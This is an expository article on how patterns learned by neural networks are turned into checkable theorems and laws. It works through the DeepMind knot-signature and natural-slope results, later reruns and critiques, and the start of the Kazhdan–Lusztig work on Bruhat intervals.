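# Turning machine-detected patterns into human-checkable theorems and scientific laws

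## What it means to turn a learned pattern into a checkable statement

Machine learning methods fit an input-output rule to examples, so no programmer has to write the rule. Since the late 2010s, mathematicians and scientists have applied these methods to objects they study, such as knots, equations and proteins, and have found that a trained model can sometimes predict a quantity for which nobody has a formula. The rule inside such a model is its *learned function*. This function produces answers, usually with some errors, but it is not in a form that a person can read. A *reconstruction* is an explicit statement (a theorem, formula or principle) that accounts for the same answers and that people can check without the model.

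Mathematicians formed conjectures from tables of data long before neural networks existed. *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) recounts that Gauss counted primes by hand and saw that roughly x/log x of them lie below x. Hadamard and de la Vallée-Poussin proved this only much later. In the 1960s Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer computed data on elliptic curves (a kind of cubic equation) and conjectured how to find a curve's rank, the number of independent infinite families of rational solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof for curves whose Selmer corank, an upper bound on the rank, is 0 or 1. *On the algebraic and analytic ranks of the twin-prime elliptic curve* (Chen, 2026) points out that the proof does not cover corank 2.

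Gauss could see his pattern in a list of counts. A neural network can fit relations among hundreds of inputs, too many for anyone to plot, but each fitted relation is represented by a large set of numbers.

### Prediction without a stated rule

Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, describes the simplest kind of neural network as a chain of steps. Each step multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds constants, replaces negative results with zero and passes the output to the next step. The weights start out random. A training program compares the network's outputs with known answers, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats.

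Anyone can print a trained network's weights and do the arithmetic, but the rule they encode is still unreadable. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) used a small network for its work on knots, with three inner layers of 300 units each. The connections between those layers alone have 180,000 weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a mathematician would have a name for.

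In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a problem whose true rule is short and known. The rule starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2, repeating this step until the result is even, then halves that result until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. The models had to predict the last number directly from the first. They were trained on about 300 million such pairs, with starting numbers up to a trillion, and the best models gave exactly the right answer in 99.7% of new cases.

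That figure does not reveal the two loops. Charton and Narayanan worked out what the models were computing by comparing the inputs they got right with those they got wrong. When the inputs were grouped by their last binary digits, a model got either nearly all of a group right (over 95%) or nearly all of it wrong (under 1% right). One model, which read and wrote its numbers in base 11, succeeded on inputs ending in binary 001 or 1011 and on almost no others. Those endings determine how many times each loop runs, so the model had learned the arithmetic for a few loop lengths, which gave it an overall accuracy of 37%. Across the models, in over 90% of failures, the calculation was correct except for the number of repetitions.

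### The notation, and a cube

Davies and colleagues introduced notation for the search for such rules. Let $z$ be an object, such as a knot or a solid. A researcher picks examples according to a *sampling distribution* $P_Z$. Each object has a description $X(z)$, which goes into the model, and a quantity $Y(z)$, which the model should predict. Training produces a function $\hat f$ with $\hat f(X(z)) \approx Y(z)$. Someone who studies $\hat f$ may then propose a candidate formula $f'$ in ordinary mathematical terms.

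Their illustration is Euler's formula for convex polyhedra, solids with flat faces and no dents or holes. Here $X(z)$ lists four numbers: vertices, edges, volume and surface area. $Y(z)$ is the number of faces. The exact relation is

$$X(z)\cdot(-1,\,1,\,0,\,0) + 2 = Y(z).$$

A cube with sides of length 1 has 8 vertices, 12 edges, volume 1 and surface area 6, so

$$8\cdot(-1) + 12\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + 6\cdot 0 + 2 = 6,$$

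and a cube does have 6 faces. With sides of length 2 the volume becomes 8 and the area 24, but both are multiplied by zero and the answer stays at 6.

A network fitted to a few thousand polyhedra might predict 5.97 faces for a cube, which rounds to the right answer. Euler's formula gives exactly 6 and shows that the number of faces does not depend on size. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that older methods of searching data could find a relation this simple. Networks are more useful when $X(z)$ has many dimensions or is a graph instead of a list of numbers, or when the relation is far from linear.

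### From a prediction to a settled claim

Turning a learned function into a statement that others can rely on takes four stages: showing that the function predicts better than chance, identifying the relevant inputs, stating an explicit formula or conjecture, and proving it or testing it independently.

Researchers check predictions first because this takes little work. They set aside part of their examples before training and measure *held-out accuracy*, the share of those examples that the model predicts correctly. This accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If 60% of the polyhedra in a collection have six faces, a program that always answers "six" scores 60%. Davies and colleagues count a relation as found when accuracy on new examples drawn from $P_Z$ is statistically better than chance. Such a result shows that $X$ carries some information about $Y$, but it does not show the form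 of the relation. Douglas and Lee (2025), in *Mathematical Data Science*, regard prediction as only a first check that a dataset has any structure worth understanding, and they add that many experiments fail it.

To find the relevant inputs, researchers use *attribution*, a method that scores how much each input affects the model's prediction. One common version, gradient saliency, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how much the prediction changes when that input changes slightly. For Euler's formula the derivatives are −1, 1, 0 and 0 for every polyhedron. Many scores keep only the size, which gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. From those scores, a mathematician would drop volume and surface area, but would still have to find the minus sign and the added 2. Researchers can then retrain the model on the high-scoring inputs alone. If its accuracy is unchanged, those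 inputs suffice.

A simpler model sometimes makes this step almost trivial. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends starting with linear models and small decision trees, because people can inspect their weights and splits, and they often perform as well as deep networks on structured mathematical data. In an early success of this approach, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), researchers applied attribution to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and arrived at a new conjecture about $E_6$ gauge groups (symmetries that occur in string theory), which mathematicians then proved.

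Stating a learned pattern as a formula or conjecture makes it precise enough to be refuted, though it adds no evidence that the pattern holds. One example involves Kronecker coefficients, which are non-negative whole numbers attached to triples of partitions of a number n (ways of writing n as a sum) and matter in the study of symmetry. Douglas and Lee report classifiers that separate zero from non-zero coefficients with about 98% accuracy. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, let a language-model agent train small models on the same problem and interpret them. Its decision trees relied mostly on the largest part of each partition, which led the agent to an inequality: if a coefficient is non-zero and the largest part of each partition is subtracted from n, none of the three results exceeds the sum of the other two. This was already a theorem of Murnaghan's. The agent then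 tried the analogous condition on the two largest parts, which had looked about as natural, but a counterexample refuted it.

A readable statement can also cover far fewer cases than the function that prompted it. Douglas and Lee describe a score for triples of partitions, with a threshold below which the Kronecker coefficient is never zero. For n = 20, about 78 million of the 246 million triples (31.8%) fall below the threshold. For the rest, the criterion does not determine whether the coefficient is zero, whereas a classifier would still give a guess. Douglas and Lee conjecture that the share of triples below the threshold does not shrink to zero as n grows.

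The remaining step is to prove the statement or test it on evidence that was not used to produce it. If the proof or test fails, the researcher usually goes back to choose new examples, new inputs or a new formula, which is why Davies and colleagues present the procedure as a loop.

### Why success is local and failure proves little

Suppose that someone trains a network only on polyhedra with exactly three edges at each vertex. Cubes, tetrahedra, dodecahedra and all prisms are of this kind. Every edge has two ends, so the number of edges is always one and a half times the number of vertices, and Euler's formula shrinks to

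$$\text{faces} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{vertices} + 2.$$

The shortened rule, faces = vertices/2 + 2, gives 6 faces for the cube, which is correct. Its held-out accuracy would also be perfect, because the held-out solids come from the same collection. But an octahedron has 6 vertices, with four edges at each, so the rule gives 5 faces when there are 8. Testing the rule on any number of additional prisms would not have exposed the error. Attribution could also mislead, because vertices and edges carry the same information in this collection. A model might rely entirely on the vertices, and the edges would then get a score of zero.

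This is why Davies and colleagues restrict what their method finds to the distribution $P_Z$. Douglas and Lee likewise describe the dataset as a sample from the population the mathematician wants to know about, which is usually infinite. A common sample is every object up to some size. This is clearly defined, but a random draw from the whole population can be more representative. With either sample, a pattern that holds for examples like those in training may still fail for other kinds. Researchers can look for such failures by moving $P_Z$ in later rounds toward regions where a counterexample seems likely. The first conjecture that Davies and colleagues formed about knots agreed with several large datasets but failed on knots built to break it.

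Poor accuracy is even harder to interpret, because a network can fail to learn a simple rule. Williamson discusses the parity of a string of zeros and ones, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A child can work this out. There are 1,024 strings of length 10, and a plain network trained on a tenth of them does not reliably get the others right, though it can succeed when trained on half. The network struggles because changing any single digit flips the answer, whereas networks do best on functions that barely change when the input barely changes. Many simple functions in pure mathematics are similarly sensitive to small changes in the input.

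How the input is encoded also matters. Charton and Narayanan reached their 99.7% with numbers in base 24, while a base-3 model trained on the same function for the same amount of time reached 25%. If they had tried only base 3, they might have concluded that a transformer could learn little of the function. A failed experiment is therefore evidence only against one combination of encoding, model and sample. Douglas and Lee advise varying these before giving up on a relation, though they accept moving on after a reasonable effort.

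### Three end products and their checks

A *theorem* is the strongest result available, and we check it with a proof. The proof covers every object in a stated class, including those no computer has generated, and a reader can follow it without knowing that a network was involved. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof, can also check it. The theorem has to state the class it covers. Euler's theorem, for example, is about convex solids. A square picture frame made of flat pieces has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, while Euler's formula would give 18 faces. The frame doesn't contradict the theorem because it has a hole and so isn't convex. A learned function doesn't come with a stated class, so its users have to discover where it stops working.

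An *empirical law* is a formula that fits observations. Researchers may find one by hand or by symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas. No proof can show that the formula holds in nature, so researchers check it against new data, most importantly with an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses examples chosen differently from those in training. Mathematics has empirical laws too. Zeng and colleagues found that the Kronecker coefficient tends to be larger when the three partitions have more distinct parts in total. When they compared triples whose totals differed by at least four, the predicted order was wrong in 0.44% of comparisons for n = 10 and 11, and in 1.41% for n = 15. The tendency held for the larger partitions, but exceptions were about three times as common, and it should not be called a theorem.

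A *mechanistic principle* is a claim about how an outcome comes about. Accurate predictions cannot establish such a claim, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every example tested. Researchers can test it by intervening, which means changing one part of the process and seeing whether the result changes as the principle implies. This is easy to do inside a neural network. Zeng and colleagues gave two agents the same predictions from a transformer trained on a problem about permutations, and asked each for a rule that picks which neighboring values to swap. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the output of one attention head (a component of the transformer) on one example was replaced with its output on another. On 249 unseen pairs of examples, that agent's rule chose a valid swap for both examples in 214 pairs, compared with 174 for the other agent's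 rule. This is one comparison on one problem, but it is direct evidence that interventions can provide information that predictions alone do not.

Intervening on a network tests a claim about the network, but a principle that describes the model correctly may still be false of the protein. Testing a claim about the protein requires altering the protein itself, for instance by substituting one of its amino acids, and measuring the effect.

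## From input scores to a theorem: the signature and geometry of knots

Davies and colleagues took one learned pattern through all four stages, from a better-than-chance prediction to a proof. The pattern connects two properties of knots that mathematicians had studied separately.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a string with its ends fused together. Two loops are the same knot if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the string or passing it through itself. Mathematicians tell knots apart with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same under every such deformation. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry, and mathematicians had proved very little about how the two kinds are related, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator*. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, mathematicians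 at Oxford, worked with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to look for a connection.

### The signature and the shape of the cusp

The algebraic invariant in this work is the *signature*, written σ(K) for a knot K. Every knot is the edge of some two-sided surface, much as a wire loop is the edge of a soap film. Mathematicians choose independent loops on such a surface, count how often each one winds around slightly shifted copies of the others and of itself, and enter the counts in a symmetric matrix. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. For the figure-eight knot, one such matrix is

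$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ -1 & -2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues √5 and −√5, so the signature is 0. The signature of a knot is always even, and every choice of surface gives the same value.

The other invariants describe the space around the knot. Most knots are *hyperbolic*, which means that this space has a hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (Craven, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) reports only 32 exceptions among the 1,701,936 knots with up to 16 crossings. Each hyperbolic knot has only one such geometry, so any length or volume in it is an invariant. The *volume*, vol(K), is the volume of the whole space around the knot. It is finite, and the figure-eight knot has the smallest, about 2.03.

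The *cusp* is a tube around the knot, inflated until it touches itself. Its boundary is a torus with a flat geometry, so cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a loop that goes once around the tube, and the other is the longitude, which runs once along the knot. If the longitude lies on the real axis of the complex plane, its length is a positive real number λ, the *longitudinal translation*. The meridian is then a complex number μ with a positive imaginary part, the *meridional translation*.

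The *injectivity radius*, inj(K), measures how narrow the space gets. A ball growing around a point eventually runs into itself because the space contains closed loops, and inj(K) is the smallest radius at which this happens anywhere outside the cusp. It is small when the space contains a short closed geodesic, a loop that is as straight as the geometry allows.

### From many inputs to three

The team used SnapPy, a program for studying three-dimensional spaces, to compute invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings. SnapPy could not find the injectivity radius for 5.2% of the smaller knots, and the failure rate reached 7.8% on datasets with more crossings.

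The network classified knots by signature, using geometric invariants as inputs. It was correct for 78% of the held-out knots, against a chance baseline of 25%. None of its errors was larger than 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are even.

To find out which inputs mattered, Davies and colleagues gave each one a gradient saliency score:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

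Here $x$ is the list of inputs for one knot, $x_i$ is its $i$-th entry, and $\mathcal X$ is the dataset. Training reduces the loss $L$, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct signature. The absolute values keep increases and decreases from canceling in the average. The team rescaled the inputs beforehand because a change of 0.01 means something different for a volume than for an angle. When the network is nearly certain of a correct answer, slightly changing an input barely changes the loss, so knots near the border between two signature values contribute most to the scores.

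The team trained the network ten times, with different starting weights and held-out knots, to see how much the scores varied. Three inputs stood out: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network with only these three inputs was as accurate as the original. The team now knew which numbers to study but had no formula.

### The natural slope

The relation between the signature and these three numbers is not linear. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots*, combined them into a single new invariant, the *natural slope*:

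$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}.$$

The slope can be described geometrically using a path that leaves the meridian at right angles and travels along the knot until it meets the meridian again. This path equals one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number, which need not be whole, is the slope. The slope is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and its absolute value grows as the parallelogram leans further.

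A plot of the signature against the slope lies close to a straight line, with σ(K) roughly half of slope(K). A linear model with the slope as its only input scored 78%, the same as the original network.

Two knots show how close the relation is. The knot $6_1$ has λ = 3.9279, μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i and signature 0. Its slope is

$$\frac{3.9279\times 0.7237}{0.7237^2+1.0160^2} = \frac{2.843}{1.556}\approx 1.83,$$

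while twice its signature is 0. The knot 12a52 leans far the other way, with λ = 27.7228, μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i and signature −8. Its slope is

$$\frac{27.7228\times(-1.2838)}{1.2838^2+0.5145^2} = \frac{-35.591}{1.913}\approx -18.61,$$

and twice its signature is −16. The gaps are 1.83 and 2.61. If someone predicted the signature by rounding half the slope to the nearest even number, $6_1$ would come out right (0.91 rounds to 0) and 12a52 would come out as −10 instead of −8.

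### The conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that the gap grows no faster than the volume. In symbols, there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K)+c_2.$$

Several large datasets, drawn from different distributions, agreed with this conjecture. The team then looked for counterexamples by building knots from braids, which are sets of strands that cross one another on the way down, and joining the top ends to the bottom ends. They generated about 36,000 examples with four, five or six strands, in which two neighboring strands cross 3 to 10 times in a row and the whole pattern repeats up to 10 times. Some of these knots violated the conjecture.

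*The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots* explains why no choice of constants can work. When three strands of a suitable knot run in the same direction through a ring and are given q full twists, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q for large q, each with a bounded error. The two quantities therefore differ by about q, while the volume stays bounded. In general, each full twist of ℓ parallel strands changes the slope by −ℓ². It changes twice the signature by −ℓ² if ℓ is even but by −(ℓ² − 1) if ℓ is odd, so the gap grows only when ℓ is odd.

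Each full twist of three strands adds six crossings to a diagram, so a census that stops at 16 crossings can contain few heavily twisted knots. Random diagrams are also unlikely to contain long runs of identical twists. Testing more knots from either source would have made the false conjecture seem more plausible.

A weaker guess failed in the same way. The team had expected the signature to have the same sign as Re(μ), and therefore as the slope, whenever the signature's absolute value exceeds the square root of the volume. They refuted this by twisting a bundle of two strands 17q times in one direction and a bundle of three strands 8q times in the other. The slope is then about −68q + 72q = 4q, and the signature is about −34q + 32q = −2q. For large q, using half the slope to predict the signature gives a large positive value when the true value is large and negative. Davies and colleagues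 still conjecture that the signs agree for almost all knots with many crossings, and that the gap between the signature and half the slope for such knots is at most the square root of the volume, up to constants.

### The theorem and its proof

The statement that they proved includes the injectivity radius. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

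Heavy twisting creates a short closed geodesic, which makes the injectivity radius small. Halving the radius makes the bound eight times as large, so it can still hold for heavily twisted knots. The theorem does not give a value for $c$. In the data, the largest value needed for any knot was just under 0.234, and the team expects that 0.3 would always be enough.

A second theorem removes the injectivity radius by correcting for the short geodesics one at a time. It states that σ(K) differs from

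$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{slope}(K)-\sum_{\gamma}\kappa(p_\gamma,q_\gamma)$$

by at most a constant times the volume. The sum runs over closed geodesics γ that are shorter than a fixed cutoff and link the knot an odd number of times, which matches the trouble with odd bundles. The length of a geodesic, together with the angle through which the space rotates along it, determines two whole numbers p and q. The correction κ(p, q) equals −σ(T(p, q)) − pq/2, where T(p, q) is the torus knot that winds around a doughnut p times one way and q times the other. The error is again proportional to the volume, as in the failed conjecture, but the formula is much longer.

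To prove the first theorem, Davies and colleagues build a surface with the knot as its edge and bound its complexity. They place as many points as possible in the space outside the cusp while keeping them at least a fixed fraction of the injectivity radius apart. Small balls around these points do not overlap, and each has a volume of at least a constant times inj(K)³, so there are at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³ points. This is the source of the inverse cube. The points are then used to cut the space into tetrahedra. Each point touches a bounded number of tetrahedra, so their total number has a bound of the same form.

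Next they take the even number n closest to the slope and draw the curve λ − nμ on the cusp. Because n is even, this curve is the edge of a surface, possibly one-sided like a Möbius strip, that crosses each tetrahedron in at most one triangle or quadrilateral. A surface with so few pieces can have only a limited number of independent loops.

The last step uses a theorem that Gordon and Litherland published in 1978. It gives the signature from any surface F with the knot as its edge, including a one-sided one:

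$$\sigma(K)=\sigma(G_F)+\tfrac12 e(F).$$

The matrix $G_F$ records how the loops on F link with each other, and e(F) measures how F twists along its edge. For the surface just built, e(F) = n, so 2σ(K) − n = 2σ($G_F$). The signature of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows, which here is the number of independent loops, so 2σ($G_F$) is at most a constant times vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³, plus a small number. Since n is within 1 of the slope, the theorem follows.

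The theorem also applies to a way of making new spaces from knots. Topologists remove a tube around a knot and glue it back differently, using a fraction to describe the new gluing. If the knot is hyperbolic, the new space usually is too, and the fractions for which it is not are called exceptional. For any hyperbolic knot, the theorem limits how far an exceptional fraction can lie from −2σ(K). For example, the (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot has signature −8 and slope about −18.2. Its exceptional fractions all lie between 16 and 20, a range that contains both −2σ(K) = 16 and the slope with its sign reversed.

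### Whether the problem needed a neural network

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought press coverage and the original article overstated the role of machine learning. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divided the knot project into eleven steps and found machine learning in only two: the network that reached 78% accuracy, and the attribution that cut the inputs to three. Mathematicians chose the invariants, defined the slope, stated both inequalities, thought of the twisted braids and wrote the proof. Specialized knot software produced the data, and the fit of signature to slope was a linear regression.

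Lackenby's account to Quanta Magazine is largely compatible with this. He recalled that the mathematicians had to weed out many patterns from the early experiments that were already known, or known to be false. He said of the formula before it included the injectivity radius, "It just wasn't quite working out." The magazine credits the mathematicians' experience for the missing term. But Davies and colleagues list the injectivity radius and the short geodesics among the inputs with the next-highest attribution scores, so the network may have contributed to that step too.

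Davis does not dispute the theorem, but he argues that the problem was too simple to require deep learning. He counts about twelve inputs (Quanta gives thirty), three of which mattered, and almost three million examples. He writes that a conventional statistical analysis "would probably have sufficed." The mathematicians' paper supports him on one point. It credits machine learning with the discovery that the signature depends on Re(μ), but it also reports that this was the strongest and most surprising correlation in the initial scatter plots, which can be made without a network. However, a plot of two quantities would not have revealed that λ and Im(μ) also matter.

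Later researchers have tested the objection, usually without intending to, because the knot data became a standard benchmark. The most common version of the dataset has about 240,000 knots. *CVKAN* (2025) describes its inputs as 13 real and two complex invariants, or 17 real numbers. *PowerMLP* (2024) reports an experiment close to what Davis had in mind. Its models predicted the signature from one invariant at a time, and the same three invariants stood out. The models were still neural networks, but screening inputs one by one is an old statistical method that needs no gradients.

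*KAN* (2024) introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection that people can inspect directly. A version with about 200 parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 81.6%, and its diagram showed the signature depending mostly on Re(μ) and slightly on Im(μ) and λ. SHI-Labs, a research group at Georgia Tech, then reran DeepMind's code with smaller ordinary networks. With a different random seed and longer training, its *CompactNet* (2024) matched the 81.6% using 122 parameters, compared with 190,214 in DeepMind's original design.

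| Model or formula | Parameters | All 17 inputs | λ and μ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, Davies and colleagues | 190,214 | 78% | about 78% |
| Same design, SHI-Labs | 190,214 | 81.38% | 80.14% |
| Two layers of 50 units, SHI-Labs | 4,164 | 87.15% | 82.65% |
| Two layers of 3 units, SHI-Labs | 122 | 81.60% | 81.69% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network, *KAN* | about 200 | 81.6% | 78.2% |
| Natural slope, as scored in *KAN* | – | – | 83.1% |
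| Direct calculation, SHI-Labs | 0 | – | 73.82% |

So Davis was right about the size of the network. A model with a few hundred parameters or fewer would have detected the relation and picked out the same inputs.

The reruns also show that the order of attribution scores can mean little. According to *KAN*, the original scores ranked Im(μ) above Re(μ), while the Kolmogorov–Arnold network relied mainly on Re(μ). Re(μ) alone gave 65.0% accuracy and Im(μ) alone 43.8%. The formula for the slope helps explain this. For 12a52, a change of 0.01 in either part of μ moves the slope by about 0.10, so scores based on small changes would be about equal for the two. But a knot and its mirror image have the same Im(μ) and opposite signatures, so Im(μ) alone cannot determine the signature's sign.

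Automatic methods have had more trouble with the formula. *KAN* reports several formulas that its software extracted from networks with λ and μ as inputs. One short formula scored 62.6%. Another scored 84.0%, slightly better than the natural slope, but it is a long nest of exponentials, sines and tangents. Only after the researchers told the software to look for a ratio of two polynomials did it return something similar to the slope:

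$$\frac{4.76\,\lambda a}{3.09\,b+6.05\,a^2+3.54\,b^2},\qquad a=\mathrm{Re}(\mu),\quad b=\mathrm{Im}(\mu).$$

This scored 82.8%. The true slope is λa/(a² + b²), and a mathematician might guess it from this result. That guess makes a proof possible, because the proof uses the slope as a geometric quantity, the direction of a curve on the cusp. The formula with 84.0% accuracy has no such meaning, but a search that ranked formulas by accuracy alone would have placed it higher. In a further experiment, the same researchers used their networks to search for relations among all the invariants, without choosing one to predict, and recovered only known ones.

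More accurate networks have since weakened one of the original conclusions. Because both scores were 78%, Davies and colleagues inferred that the slope captured everything their network had extracted from the geometry. This was true of that network, but *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* (2026) points out that the published code stopped training very early, which probably left the network underfitted. With two layers of 50 units, SHI-Labs reached 87.15%, about four points above the best score for the slope.

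So the geometry contains information about the signature that the slope leaves out. Some of it comes from inputs that the original team discarded, since the same network loses 4.5 points when given only λ and μ. This may be because the gap between slope and signature can depend on short geodesics, as the theorems show, and the discarded inputs include measurements of these. Despite their high accuracy, the complex-valued networks in *CVKAN* learned nothing about knots with signature −12 or 12, because the data contain so few.

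A larger search suggests that relations like this one are rare. Craven and colleagues trained networks on almost 200,000 combinations of knot invariants, with up to three inputs each, and filtered out cases where fewer inputs were enough. Nearly all of their most interesting results related one invariant to another, and simpler tests might also detect such relations. Some are still unexplained. For example, no known theorem explains why the Jones polynomial, an algebraic invariant, predicts an integer invariant called ε with 96% accuracy, against a baseline of 47%.

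Davis's objection applied only to the work on knots. He accepted that ordinary statistics would not have been enough for the same team's work on Bruhat intervals, where a single input can be a graph with 362,880 nodes.

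## From important subgraphs to a formula: Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

The graphs that Davis exempted from his criticism come from representation theory, which uses linear algebra to study symmetry. Each graph belongs to a pair of permutations, which also has a polynomial of a kind that David Kazhdan and George Lusztig introduced in 1979. In the 1980s Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, and the parts of the graph that most affected its predictions led them to a new formula.

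### Permutations as a graph

A permutation of the numbers 1 to N is an ordering of them, such as 3412. The permutations of 1 to N form the symmetric group $S_N$. The *length* of a permutation is the number of pairs in which the larger number comes first. In 3412 these pairs are 3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, and 4 and 2, so the length is 4. The permutation 1324 has length 1.

Swapping two numbers, an operation called a *reflection*, always changes the length. Draw an arrow from u to v whenever one swap turns u into v and v is longer. The *Bruhat interval* [u, v] consists of every permutation on a path of arrows from u to v, including u and v, with all the arrows among them. The interval from 1324 to 3412 has ten permutations:

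| Length | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3412 |
| 3 | 3214, 3142, 1432, 2413 |
| 2 | 2314, 3124, 1342, 1423 |
| 1 | 1324 |

It has 16 arrows. Four lead up from 1324 and four lead into 3412. The other eight connect the eight permutations in the middle in a ring, with each permutation of length 2 leading to two of length 3 (2314 leads to 3214 and 2413, for instance).

The interval from 2143 to 4231 also has ten permutations. If we erase the names and keep only the dots and arrows, the two intervals have the same graph.

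### From the graph to the polynomial

The usual calculation needs the names. Label each arrow with the two numbers it swaps, and put the labels in dictionary order: (1 2), (1 3), (1 4), (2 3), (2 4), (3 4). A path is *increasing* if its labels appear in this order. Write ℓ for the difference in length between u and v. An auxiliary polynomial $R_{u,v}(q)$ is the sum, over all increasing paths from u to v, of

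$$q^{(\ell-h)/2}(q-1)^h,$$

where h is the number of arrows in the path. Eight paths lead from 1324 to 3412, each with three arrows. Only one is increasing, with labels (1 2), (2 3) and (2 4), so $R = (q-1)^3$.

The Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial $P_{u,v}(q)$ is 1 when u = v. Otherwise it is the only polynomial of degree at most (ℓ − 1)/2 that satisfies

$$q^{\ell}P_{u,v}(1/q)=\sum_{x\in[u,v]}R_{u,x}(q)\,P_{x,v}(q).$$

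In the example, $P_{x,v}$ is 1 for each of the nine permutations x above 1324. Four of them are one step up, four are two steps up and one is three steps up. Moving the unknown polynomial to the left gives

$$q^3P(1/q)-P(q)=4(q-1)+4(q-1)^2+(q-1)^3=q^3+q^2-q-1.$$

P has degree at most 1, so the terms −q − 1 must come from −P(q), which gives P = 1 + q. The interval from 2143 to 4231 also gives 1 + q.

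The *combinatorial invariance conjecture* predicts this agreement for every two intervals with the same unlabelled graph. This is surprising because the labels determine which paths are increasing. The polynomials have been hard to understand from their definition. Kazhdan and Lusztig conjectured that the coefficients are never negative, but Ben Elias and Geordie Williamson did not prove this until 2014, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*. Williamson later worked with DeepMind on combinatorial invariance.

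### A network that works along the arrows

The team generated intervals in symmetric groups up to $S_9$, which alone has many billions of intervals, most with simple polynomials. They used known equivalences to reduce the number to about 2.9 million, then kept one interval for each distinct polynomial among graphs with the same number of nodes. This left 24,322 graphs, of which they used 80% for training and the rest for testing. This sampling gives rare polynomials far more weight than a random draw from $S_9$ would, so the accuracies below do not measure performance on typical intervals.

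The model was a message-passing neural network, which attaches a list of numbers to every node of a graph and repeatedly updates each list using those of neighboring nodes. Each list had 128 numbers, and the only initial information was how many arrows entered and left the node. The network updated the lists four times, passing information along the arrows in both directions. Davies and colleagues chose this design because known algorithms compute the polynomials from labelled intervals in a similar way, but they did not give the network the labels. The network predicted each coefficient of the polynomial as a separate classification problem.

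Held-out accuracy ranged from about 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. Four rounds of local updates can express only fairly simple functions, so the team took these results as some evidence that a general rule existed. They also varied how they presented the intervals to the network. Accuracy improved most, to between 95.6% and 99%, when they gave it only a particular subgraph of each interval, inspired by a 2001 paper by Tom Braden and Robert MacPherson.

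### Which arrows mattered

To see what the network relied on, the team applied gradient attribution to nodes instead of a fixed list of inputs. They kept the nodes with scores above the 99th percentile and the arrows between them, and called the result the salient subgraph. Then they looked up the labels they had withheld from the network and counted the swaps that appeared.

Simple reflections, which swap two consecutive numbers such as 3 and 4, were rarer in the salient subgraphs than in the dataset. Extremal reflections, which involve the smallest or the largest number, were more common. The team retrained the model ten times and compared the results with ten random samples of the same size from the dataset. A negative t-statistic means over-representation. The t-statistics were 25.7 for simple reflections (p = 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰) and −13.8 for extremal ones (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷). The remaining reflections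 were slightly over-represented (t = −3.2, p = 0.01). The effect appeared in predictions of the coefficients of q³ and q⁴, which mathematicians understand least, and it persisted when the team set the threshold anywhere from the 95th to the 99.5th percentile.

These tests rule out an accident of one training run, but they do not explain why extremal reflections should matter, which the mathematicians had to work out themselves. The definition of the polynomials already suggested that simple reflections would behave differently from the rest, but nothing obvious singled out the extremal ones, and the labels cannot be recovered from an unlabelled graph.

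### The hypercube decomposition

They found a way to cut an interval in two. In the example, the top permutation is 3412, which has its largest number, 4, in second place. The upper part consists of the four permutations in the interval with 4 in that place: 1423, 1432, 2413 and 3412. Deleting the 4 from each leaves 123, 132, 213 and 312, which form an interval in $S_3$. Every arrow that enters the upper part from the rest of the graph moves the 4, so its label is an extremal reflection.

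The entering arrows also fit together into cubes. Two of them lead into 3412, one from 3214 and one from 3142. Both of those permutations have an arrow from 3124, so the four permutations form a square, or two-dimensional cube. In larger intervals, several entering arrows can span a higher-dimensional cube, called a *hypercube*.

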